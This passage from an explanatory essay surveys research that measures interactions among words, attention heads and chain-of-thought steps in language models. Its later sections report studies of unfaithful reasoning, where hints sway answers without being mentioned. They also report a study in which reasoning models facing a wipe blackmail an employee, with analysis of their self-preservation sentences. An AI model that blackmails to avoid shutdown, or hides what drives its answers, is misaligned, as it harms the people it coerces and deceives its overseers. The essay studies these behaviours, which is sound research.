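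*All for One* (2025) disagrees, at least in part. It identifies a single subgraph that handles problems with two or three numbers, whether the prompt is "3 + 4 + 5" or "The sum of 3 and 4 is", and finds no sign that models complete one step in earlier layers and the next in later ones. *Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies mixed expressions and describes a model that first parses the whole expression, then uses attention heads to gather information at the last token, where the result forms.

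These findings come from different models and prompts, so they may all be right. A model's internal state could also contain a partial result that the model never uses. One could check this by changing the 10 in the internal state to a 12. If the answer moves from 13 to 15, the model uses the partial result.

Studies also seem to disagree about the layer at which the answer appears. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer from each layer's state, and in Llama3-8B these succeeded from layer 16 of 32. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) instead used early decoding, which converts an intermediate layer's state directly into a next-token prediction. It found that models recognize an arithmetic task early, but that the correct result appears only in the final layers. Both results may hold, because a trained classifier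 can pick up an answer in a form that the model's own output step can't yet convert into a prediction.

### Where the findings agree

Interaction and circuit analyses both indicate that models good at arithmetic depend mainly on the numbers and the operator. The circuit work also traces a path through the model, from attention heads that collect the numbers to MLP layers that use them. The operator interactions on two-operator problems are consistent with the finding that models parse the expression before they calculate, but they would fit other explanations too.

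Nikankin and colleagues have no result comparable to the one about background. Their prompts contain only two numbers, an operator and an equals sign, so there is no background for a model to depend on. They also searched for the circuit only on problems that the model got right, whereas the interaction study's background result is about weak models. Testing the background result with a circuit method would require prompts with more words and some problems that the model gets wrong.

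The layers are also hard to compare. Suppose operand-operator interactions became strong at layer 10 of a model, but a classifier could decode the answer only from layer 16 onward. These results would not contradict each other, because a hidden state can depend on "3", "plus" and "5" together long before it encodes 8.

An interaction analysis would miss the heuristics because it compares a number's presence with its absence, while the activity of the neuron for results between 150 and 180 depends on which numbers are present. To see this neuron's pattern, researchers plot its activity over a grid of number pairs. In principle, one could compute interactions for every pair on the grid and look for changes where the result crosses 150 or 180. But many neurons contribute to each answer, so any one neuron's pattern would be hard to see in their combined effect.

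The circuit method can also miss parts of the computation. Patching one component at a time can overlook effects that need two components together, which is a reason to compute interactions between attention heads as well. Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the rest of the model with its average activity on arithmetic prompts, and those averages still carry the information that the prompt is arithmetic. The circuit could therefore leave out components that only recognize the task without lowering its 96% score.

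### Do interactions reveal the mechanism?

Wen and colleagues claim that interactions are faithful explanations, and Wen argues in the slides that a series of theoretical guarantees has proven this. Lou and colleagues similarly claim to quantify the "precise" memorization and reasoning effects that an LLM uses.

The guarantees don't establish how a model computes its output. The matching theorem holds for any table of numbers, so it holds equally for the gates and for a + b − 2ab. The capability to encode an interaction also isn't a mechanism in the sense that circuit researchers use the word. If a calculator's display depends jointly on three keys, any account of its wiring has to explain that dependence, but the dependence doesn't describe the wiring.

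The strong claim has some support, because the states of intermediate layers are internal to the model, and the way interactions change from layer to layer could rule out some accounts of the mechanism. If a model's state at the last position showed no joint dependence on the two numbers until layer 16, the model could not have computed their sum there at layer 10. But many mechanisms would satisfy this constraint.

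The Berkeley group's claims are mostly more modest. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX identifies a small number of interactions that significantly change a model's output. An account of SPEX on AIhub goes a little further, saying that complex interactions are "driving the model's output". *ProxySPEX* treats mechanistic interpretability as a separate task, in which the method must analyze attention heads instead of words. On this view, interactions between inputs show what a circuit has to account for, but researchers still have to find the circuit itself.

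The arithmetic evidence supports this division of labour and suggests a way to combine the two methods. Suppose interactions show that a weak model's answer to "What is 3 plus 5?" depends heavily on "What". An analyst could then replace the activations at that word, one layer at a time, with those from a differently worded question that the model answers correctly. If the answer changes to 8 at some layer, the analyst can start looking for the faulty component there. If it never changes, the dependence on "What" may be a side effect of masking, because a question without its first word is unusual text.

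## Attention heads: interactions between parts inside the model

A search for circuits can use interactions directly if the units are the model's own components, such as attention heads. The formulas stay the same, and only the masking and the value function change.

### Sets of heads in place of sets of words

At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, sums information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the model's running state. The heads in a layer do this in parallel, and an MLP then processes the combined result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total.

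*ProxySPEX* masks a head by setting its output to zero and leaves the prompt unchanged. The value function is the model's accuracy on a set of exam questions when only the chosen heads are active, so each value summarizes many prompts. The questions come from the high-school US history part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests. *ProxySPEX* uses the first 120 questions to measure the value function and the other 111 for testing.

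The researchers studied three groups of layers separately: 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. Each group has 96 heads, and all heads outside the group stayed on. For each group they tried 5,000 random masks, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They fitted ProxySPEX and LASSO to the results and used each fitted formula to choose which heads to keep. With LASSO, this means keeping the heads with the largest weights. With ProxySPEX, how useful a head is depends on which others stay, so choosing heads is a small optimization problem. The third method was to try 5,000 random sets of the required size and keep the one that did best on the 120 questions.

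The heads that ProxySPEX selected gave the highest test accuracy in every layer group and at every level of pruning. Butler and colleagues add that pruning this way can raise accuracy above the full model's.

With 111 test questions, though, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance. The consistent ranking is some evidence against that, but every comparison uses the same questions. The random search is also a weak baseline, since the best of 5,000 scores on 120 questions is partly due to luck. LASSO is a fairer comparison because it used the same data.

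LASSO does about as well as ProxySPEX on a different task. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the five heads in the same Llama model whose removal most reduces its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Removing the heads chosen by their additive method, LASSO, lowered accuracy by 41.1 points after 300 evaluations, compared with 41.9 points for ProxySPEX after 500. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual number of evaluations, but it searched only 96 heads, while LASSO searched all 1,024.

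The two results are compatible. Two heads account for most of the damage on GSM8K, and removing just those two lowers accuracy by 35 points, so scoring each head separately is enough to find them. Someone who prunes dozens of heads at once also has to avoid removing both a head and its substitute.

### Interactions in early and late layers

Butler and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in accuracy came from single heads and how much from interactions. They squared the Fourier coefficients and summed them separately for single heads, sets of heads within one layer and sets that span layers. Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for a much larger share in the deeper layers. The researchers report that most of the contribution there comes from heads in the same layer.

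That is more than an even spread would give. The 96 heads form 4,560 pairs, but only about a third of the pairs and about a tenth of the groups of three lie within one layer.

Part of the effect could come from the masking procedure. When some heads in a layer are off, the researchers scale up the layer's output to compensate, so if 16 of 32 heads remain, they double it. Each head's effect then depends on how many other heads in the layer are on, which creates an interaction within the layer even if the heads' effects are otherwise additive. But for 32 such heads, this interaction would be only about 3% of the total, too little to explain the result.

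Butler and colleagues write that heads in the early layers work in a mostly linear regime and contribute largely independently. This description needs more caution, because heads that depend on each other can also produce mostly linear variation. Suppose accuracy depends on two heads that are useless without each other, like the two documents needed to find the singer's birthplace. Each head's Fourier coefficient then has the same magnitude as the pair's, so two thirds of the variation counts as linear.

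A few indispensable heads could have a similar effect. Bair and colleagues found that switching off a single head in the second layer of this model lowered its average score on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, by 38 points. On GSM8K, the model often kept repeating one sentence. If the model fails without one such head, that head will produce a linear effect much larger than the interactions among the others.

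### Heads that stand in for each other

Researchers have studied backup heads most closely in GPT-2 small (2019), on indirect object identification (IOI). Given a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Name mover heads copy the name to the end of the sentence. Researchers usually score the model by how much more strongly it predicts "Mary" than "John".

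Suppose two heads can both do this job, with these made-up scores:

| Heads kept | Score |
|---|---|
| both | 3.0 |
| only a | 2.8 |
| only b | 2.7 |
| neither | 0.5 |

Removing head *a* lowers the score from 3.0 to 2.7, and removing head *b* lowers it to 2.8, so anyone who tests heads one at a time would probably dismiss both. Removing both heads lowers the score to 0.5. Their AND interaction is 3.0 − 2.8 − 2.7 + 0.5 = −2.0, which marks them as redundant.

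Some papers use drops in score instead, which reverses the sign. Here the joint drop exceeds the sum of the single drops by 2.0. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) calls such an excess "coupling" and a shortfall "redundancy". It reports a shortfall of 1.8 between attention heads and MLP components in AlphaMed-8B, a medical model, where the single effects add up to about 7.6. If those effects are drops in score, two parts that need each other would produce a shortfall, because removing either one already causes the drop. The shortfall could also mean that the score had little further to fall. The paper notes that this is a single, unreplicated measurement.

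In real models, a backup head can be nearly idle until the main heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, a documented backup. Its direct contribution to the preference for the right name was 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the researchers removed the main name movers. A randomly chosen head's contribution stayed near zero. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it isn't limited to this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many of the later-layer heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, though the repair was usually incomplete.

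Self-repair can also happen without a substitute. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that GPT-2 small has negative heads, which make a name less likely when other heads have promoted it. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads suppress the name less because there is less promotion to counteract. Two of these heads explained 39% of the self-repair.

Negative heads and backup heads can both have a negative interaction with a name mover. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the score, and a negative head subtracts 1 only when the name mover is on. The score is 2 with both heads on, 3 with only the name mover on, and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 2 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −1. Removing only the second head distinguishes the two cases, because the score rises if that head is a negative head and falls slightly if it is a backup head.

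### AND and OR gates in circuits

Interchangeable heads cause trouble for anyone searching for a circuit. Most searches patch activations from an altered prompt into a normal run of the model, a procedure called noising. One can also start from the altered prompt and restore the normal activations, which is called denoising. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that each procedure has its own blind spot. They sort the connections into a component by three types of gate:

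| Gate | Loss from removing a | Gain from restoring only a | Loss from removing both | AND interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: needs a and b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER: a and b add up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Noising one input at a time misses OR gates, and denoising one at a time misses AND gates. The two methods differ in their starting point, in the same way that the OR and AND formulas do.

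A search that goes through the connections in order may still find only one input of an OR gate. It keeps whichever input it tests second, because that input becomes indispensable once the other is removed. Chen and colleagues ran searches with 30 random seeds and found that combining noising and denoising made the circuits more alike. The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the usual ones, but removing them from the model did more damage, as one would expect if the usual circuits miss some of the backups.

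They removed one or two connections at a time from GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Removing one connection to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one connection to an OR gate had little effect. These results follow almost directly from how they sorted the connections, since they classed a connection as OR if only denoising found it. Their comparison with an earlier map of the IOI circuit is more informative. OR gates almost always received connections from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions. The map's head labels didn't depend on these gates, so the match is some evidence that OR gates connect heads that back each other up.

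Testing all 523,776 pairs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B directly would take about ten days on one GPU, at the 1.7 seconds that each evaluation took in *ProxySPEX*. Testing all groups of three would take more than nine years. Testing only pairs can also miss interactions. If three heads can each do a job alone, removing any two of them changes nothing. A random mask that switches off half the heads has a one in eight chance of removing all three, so 5,000 such masks provide plenty of evidence about them.

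But random masking reveals a backup head only if that head is among those being masked. In the history study, a head in layer 20 that backs up one in layer 15 would never be masked, so the layer 15 head would look unimportant.

When there are few heads, researchers can test every combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) tests all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the IOI circuit. For each head, it compares what the head adds when the other nine are off with the least and the most it adds in any combination. The difference between the first value and the least is the head's redundancy, and the difference between the first value and the most is its synergy. In the table above, each input of the OR gate has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0, while each input of the AND gate has a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1.

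This separated backup heads from heads that work together. It also allows a head to be redundant in one combination and synergistic in another, which a single averaged score can hide. However, each number depends on the most extreme of 512 combinations, which may hardly resemble the working model.

### Synergy scores from attention patterns

Another approach computes interactions from the heads' activity without switching any heads off. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) ran BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama on 500 GSM8K problems and recorded which positions got each head's largest attention weight. The value of a set of heads is the joint entropy of these records, which measures how much they vary between problems. Every group of three heads had a negative interaction, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy.

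The paper uses signs inconsistently. Its general definition is the AND formula, which for two heads gives H(i, j) − H(i) − H(j). Its formula for pairs is H(i) + H(j) − H(i, j), which has the opposite sign. An appendix adds the missing minus sign, which is equivalent to using −H as the value. In the published results, which follow the appendix, pairs are positive and trios are negative. Under the general definition in the main text, every sign would flip and the trios would count as synergy.

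Redundancy is the better label. If three heads had identical records with entropy h, they would be fully redundant, and the AND formula would give h − 3h + 3h = h, or −h with the appendix's sign.

The small sample is a more serious problem. An entropy estimated from 500 records can't exceed ln 500, about 6.215, and reaches that maximum when all the records differ. In BERT, nearly all the pair scores are 6.215. In GPT-2, the paper reports a score of −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2 together, and notes that head 1 varies less than the others. If head 1 has an entropy of 5.403 and all the other entropies are at the maximum, the formula gives exactly −5.403.

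A head's record covers a whole problem, so the records for 500 different problems will nearly all differ, whatever the heads do. The scores therefore seem mainly to reflect differences between the problems. They would be more convincing if they were much lower after shuffling the records so that the heads no longer share information about the same problem.

Bouchaffra also used the scores to prune GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4. Random pruning raised it to about 38. But when the joint entropies are at their maximum, the ranking within a layer depends only on each head's own entropy. In that case, the experiment suggests that heads with more varied attention matter more, which may well be true, but it doesn't test synergy.

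*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) also ranks heads by a synergy score and then disturbs them. Disturbing the most synergistic quarter did more damage than disturbing random heads. This shows that the ranking finds important heads, but each could be important on its own. To show that they depend on each other, one would have to compare the joint damage with the damage from disturbing each head alone.

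### Different ways to switch off a head

Measuring a head's effect requires a reference state, just as measuring a word's effect does. Suppose a head adds 5 to the input of a later component on every prompt, and 1 more when the right answer is "Mary", which it is in half of them. On a "Mary" prompt, zeroing the head removes 6, while replacing its output with its average of 5.5 removes only 0.5. Zeroing measures whether the model depends on the head at all, including the constant part that later layers have learned to use. Averaging comes closer to measuring the head's contribution to this particular answer.

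Resampling replaces a head's output with its output on another text. Each head's output therefore stays within its normal range, although the combination of outputs may be unusual. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the other prompt differs as little as possible from the original but has a different answer. Another method, used in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), spreads the head's attention evenly over all earlier positions. The head then still moves information but no longer draws more from some positions than from others.

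Interactions can differ between these methods, and the history study used only zeroing. Repeating it with the heads' outputs replaced by their averages would show whether the within-layer interactions come from what the heads contribute to history questions or from the disruption of removing half of a layer. Self-repair has already been observed without zeroing, since the measurements in Pythia-1B used resampling.

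Accuracy is also a coarse target. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the score of the right answer. If the model needs an increase of 1.5 to get a question right, both heads are necessary, and accuracy shows an AND interaction. If it needs only 0.5, either head is enough, and accuracy shows redundancy. Yet the heads' effects on the score are additive in both cases. Measuring the margin between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one would avoid this problem.

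Accuracy on one subject also doesn't show that the chosen heads have anything to do with history. In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found a head whose removal reduced MMLU accuracy to near chance while the models kept other language abilities, apparently because the head handles multiple-choice knowledge questions in general. They found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model, but its history heads could still be partly multiple-choice heads. Testing the pruned model on other MMLU subjects, and on history questions without answer options, would help show whether they are.

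### From cooperation to computation

Even a reliable interaction between heads doesn't show what each head does. A large AND interaction between two heads could arise because one finds a fact and the other copies it, or because each supplies half of the answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to look at what each head reads and writes.

For the backup name movers, *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this by checking which words the heads attend to from the end of the sentence. Backups attend mostly to the correct name, unlike control heads. This measure separated the two groups almost perfectly and correlated only weakly with the scores from removing heads, so it is largely separate evidence.

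Something similar is possible for the two heads behind most of the damage on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues had found both in their arithmetic circuit, where one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Since a sum needs both numbers, one would expect a positive AND interaction between the two heads. Bair and colleagues treated such effects as noise and didn't measure this interaction. Measuring it would take only four evaluations: with both heads, with each alone and with neither.

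## Written reasoning: interactions between its steps

Four evaluations are also enough to measure the interaction between two steps of a model's written reasoning: one with both steps, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. The measurement is useful even though the text already looks like an explanation, because several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that an answer can depend on things that aren't in the text, and can stay the same when much of the text is missing.

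### What the text leaves open

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two standards of faithful reasoning. The first requires only that the written steps and the answer be correct. The second also requires that the answer follow from a written step after someone changes it. A model that works out the answer internally and then adds correct steps meets only the first standard.

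*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests whether a model uses a written step by changing the step so that it implies a specific new answer. For example, suppose a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. Asked how many blue golf balls there are, the model writes "16 / 2 = 8" and answers 4. If we change the 8 to a 6, a model that uses this step should answer 3. This test is stricter than checking whether accuracy falls, because an answer of 5 would also lower accuracy but would show only that the edit disrupted the model's reasoning.

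Another kind of test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that the share of cases in which a reasoning model mentioned relying on such a hint was often below 20%.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish 100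 times from each point. As they included more sentences, the hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without a jump at any one sentence.

They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning the model actually reasons its way to the answer, but the hint biases many small choices on the way. I think the experiment supports only part of this, because a justification made up after the fact could also persuade, sentence by sentence, a model that hasn't seen the hint. The experiment does show that the text can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, so a reader who searches the text for one false statement may not find any.

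### When the answer stops changing

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut models off after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer at once. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. These averages hide large differences between tasks:

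| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 647 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 555 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 148 |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 847 |

(The table counts every change. The average of 760 tokens seems to come from smoothed data that ignore brief flips, since the last column averages only about 550.)

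On the maths problems, the answer changed during the reasoning in four out of five cases. Tool choice seems to need hardly any reasoning, and it lowers the average considerably.

"Decide" also overstates what a forced answer measures. If a model guesses 4, checks the guess and keeps it, the forced answer never changes, even though the check could have overturned a wrong guess. The early-stopping experiment in the same paper is more informative about the late text. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to predict when the answer had settled. Stopping there saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. On the numeric problems, saving 1,000 tokens reduced accuracy by about 4%. Much, but not all, of the late text can therefore be cut on these tasks.

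### Two steps as units

Suppose the model writes two steps about the juggler. Step A is "16 / 2 = 8", and step B is "So there are 8 golf balls". The steps are the units, the analyst masks a step by deleting it, and v is the probability of the right answer:

| Steps kept | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 |
| only A | 0.7 |
| only B | 0.9 |
| both | 0.95 |

The interaction is 0.95 − 0.7 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.55. The steps are redundant because B repeats A's result, so either one is nearly enough. Deleting A from the full text lowers v by only 0.05, but adding A when B is absent raises v by 0.6. Testing one step at a time would therefore make A look unnecessary, as with backup heads.

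As with the failure rates in the trolley puzzle, some of the −0.55 comes from measuring the interaction in probabilities. If the effects of A and B on the log-odds added up, the interaction in probabilities would still be −0.51. In log-odds, the values in the table give an interaction of −2.3, whereas additive effects would give 0, so the two steps do overlap.

The interaction between A and B is symmetric, so it doesn't show that A came first or that the model wrote B because of A. To show that, the analyst has to have the model generate text.

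### Deleting a step or letting the model continue

One procedure deletes step A, keeps the rest of the text unchanged and scores the answer. The other deletes step A and has the model generate the rest of the text again from that point, many times.

Suppose the model always writes B after A, but without A it writes B in only a quarter of its continuations. If A is removed and the rest is regenerated, the right answer has a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Removing A lowers this probability by 0.65 under regeneration, but by only 0.05 under deletion. Both figures are correct. Deletion measures how much the answer depends on A's words once the rest of the text exists, while regeneration measures how the outcome would change if the model hadn't written A there, including A's role in producing B.

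Regeneration can also understate A's role, because the model may write A again. If it does so in half the continuations, the average probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30, or about 0.63, and A seems to matter half as much. To avoid this, Macar and colleagues resample until the content no longer reappears, and they count the attempts.

Macar and colleagues applied this method to a scenario in which a model learns from company emails that it will be wiped and that the man responsible is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. But the emails about the wipe were still in the prompt. If a sentence about self-preservation repeats what the prompt already implies, the two are redundant,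 and removing the sentence will have little effect even if the threat of being wiped drives the behaviour. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive. Removing the sentences and the emails, separately and together, would measure the interaction between them.

A third option is to replace a step instead of removing it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) swaps in a step that contradicts the original and has the model redo everything after it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, removal tests whether a model needs its reasoning, while an inserted error tests whether the reasoning constrains what follows.

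The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail reasoning. Sentences the model itself produced at that point changed the blackmail rate much more than sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning, which had little effect. Some kinds of sentence produced by the model eliminated blackmail. This is another case of the reference-state problem, since a model may ignore or correct a sentence that doesn't fit what it was writing.

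### Thought Anchors and sentence-to-sentence effects

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, made the most detailed comparison of these procedures. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard maths problems that a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model solves 25 to 75% of the time. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

Forcing the model to answer after each sentence made calculations seem to matter most. Resampling from each sentence 100 times, and counting only replacements with a different meaning, instead showed that plans and expressions of doubt mattered most. A likely reason is that once a model has settled on a plan, the calculation follows almost automatically.

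In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, not 20, because each base-16 digit takes four binary digits but the first 6 (0110) loses its leading zero. The model's reasoning initially leads towards 20. Its chance of ending with the right answer rises sharply from sentence 13, where it starts converting the number to decimal. Forced answers don't show this turning point, because the model has only started the conversion and can't give the result yet.

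Bogdan and colleagues also measured the effect of each sentence on later sentences in two ways. With resampling, they compared how often a later sentence appears when the earlier one is present and when it is replaced with something different. This measures total influence, including influence that passes through sentences in between. With attention suppression, which is meant to measure only direct influence, they kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and recorded how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

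The two measures agreed in direction for 19 of the 20 texts, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the measures capture different things and resampling is noisy. I would not rely on either measure for a particular pair of sentences without checking the other.

Both measures capture the effect of one sentence on another, whereas an interaction is the joint effect of two steps on something else, such as the answer. In the juggler example, A raises the model's chance of writing B by 0.75, and the interaction of A and B on the answer is −0.55. We couldn't calculate either number from the other.

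### Studies that come closer to interactions

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) also scores the influence of every step on every later one. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one step at a time from the fixed text, records how likely the model is to produce each later step, and fits a linear formula to the results. A second version also deletes random pairs of steps, which provides the scores needed to calculate interactions, but the formula has no interaction terms.

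*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) splits the information that a step and all earlier steps jointly contain about the answer into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. An AND interaction computed from the same information would equal the synergy minus the redundancy, so it can be small even when both are large.

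They illustrate this with an answer made of three random bits. One source contains the first two bits and a scrambled copy of the third. The other contains the second bit and the key to the scrambling. Together the sources contain three bits of information about the answer, and separately they contain two and one, so the interaction is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0, even though both sources contain the second bit and the third can be recovered only by combining them.

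The estimates are less convincing than the theory. To get enough data, Halder and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite each solution with up to 50 sets of new numbers. They turned every step into a vector with a small text encoder and sorted the vectors into ten clusters. The current step, the earlier steps and the answer can each fall into any of ten clusters, which leaves 1,000 possible combinations to estimate from about 50 examples. The procedure never intervenes on the model that wrote the reasoning, so it describes how the texts relate to the answers, not what the model used.

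On PRMBench, a collection of solutions with labels for redundant steps, their measure was right 61.9% of the time, about 10 percentage points better than comparing the meaning of the steps. They also report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between repetitiveness and length on school maths problems. But their score for a whole text counts its repetitive steps without dividing by the total, so longer texts will tend to score higher anyway.

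Other studies apply Shapley values to steps that the model did not write. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scores the mathematical expressions in a prompt's worked examples, and assumes that redundancy between expressions is rare. *SkillShapley* (2026) scores the steps in an AI agent's instructions. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values reduced performance faster than removing the steps that ranked highest when deleted one at a time, as one would expect if some instructions can substitute for each other.

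Two papers on related problems measure true pairwise interactions. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) measures them between earlier and later inputs to a robot's control model, averaging over selections of the other inputs. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) measures them between parts of a puzzle, such as the chain of facts and the answer options.

| Study | Units | What it measures |
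|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Sentences of the reasoning | Answer after each sentence; no interactions |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Sentences of the reasoning | Effect of one sentence on the answer or on another sentence; no interactions |
| Macar and colleagues | Sentences of the reasoning | Effect of one sentence on the outcome; no interactions |
| Wei and colleagues | Steps and parts of the prompt | Effect of one unit on another; no interactions |
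| Halder and colleagues | A step and all earlier steps | Redundancy and synergy in rewritten texts, without intervening on the model |
| Xin and colleagues | Expressions in worked examples | One Shapley value each; no interactions |
| *SkillShapley* | Steps of an agent's instructions | One Shapley value each; no interactions |
| *IMPACT-VLA* | Inputs to a robot | True pairwise interactions |
| *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* | Parts of a puzzle | True pairwise interactions |

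So none of these studies masks several of a model's own written steps and computes their interaction, as in the juggler example.

### Order, length and chance

Leo Gao proposed Shapley values for written reasoning in 2023, in the forum post *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*. A commenter objected that Shapley values let players join in any order, while order matters in a text. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the orders are used only for averaging, and every masked version can keep the remaining steps in their original sequence. In the juggler example, averaging over all orders gives A 0.325 and B 0.525. Using only the order in which the model wrote the steps would give A 0.6 and B 0.25, which are the changes in the forced answer after each step.

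The harder problem is that some masked versions make no sense. "Subtracting this from the previous result" is unclear without the previous result, although "So there are 8 golf balls" still makes sense without the calculation. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* warns that deleting sentences can break a chain, so the values describe dependence under that particular deletion rather than a causal mechanism.

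Longer texts make this worse, since a text of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs. ProxySPEX would need roughly 2,000 to 8,000 scored deletions, which is feasible, but each of its random masks would delete about half of the reasoning. Regeneration avoids such fragments but needs many complete continuations for every set of steps. The analyst also can't control whether B appears, because the model generates the text that may contain it. Discarding the continuations that contain B would help, but the remaining ones may differ in other ways too.

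Answers also vary from one continuation to the next. With 100 continuations for each of the four conditions, the interaction of −0.55 would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough. For an interaction of 0.05, a standard error one quarter the size of the interaction would take about 2,800 continuations per condition. A single text may not end in the model's most common answer. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) let models continue from many intermediate points and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy by up to 13% on a 2024 mathematics competition.

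### Computation outside the text

A model computes internal states at every token it writes, which it can use when writing later tokens. Deleting a step therefore removes both its words and the computation the model did while processing them. Replacing the step with neutral text of the same length would help separate their effects. If the answer changed after the deletion but not after the replacement, the model probably needed the extra computation more than the words.

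Some reasoning may never appear in the text. The models in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* can process a puzzle several times internally. With more passes, the Shapley values concentrated on the sentences relevant to the answer, so the models' use of the input changed without any written step showing it.

*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) argues that leaving steps unwritten can force a model to learn higher-order interactions. To solve 3 + 5 × 2, a model that has written "5 × 2 = 10" only has to combine 3 and 10, while a model that writes no steps has to get 13 from all three numbers. Masking the numbers in the question would show that the second model's answer depends on all three together, whether or not it computed the 10 internally.
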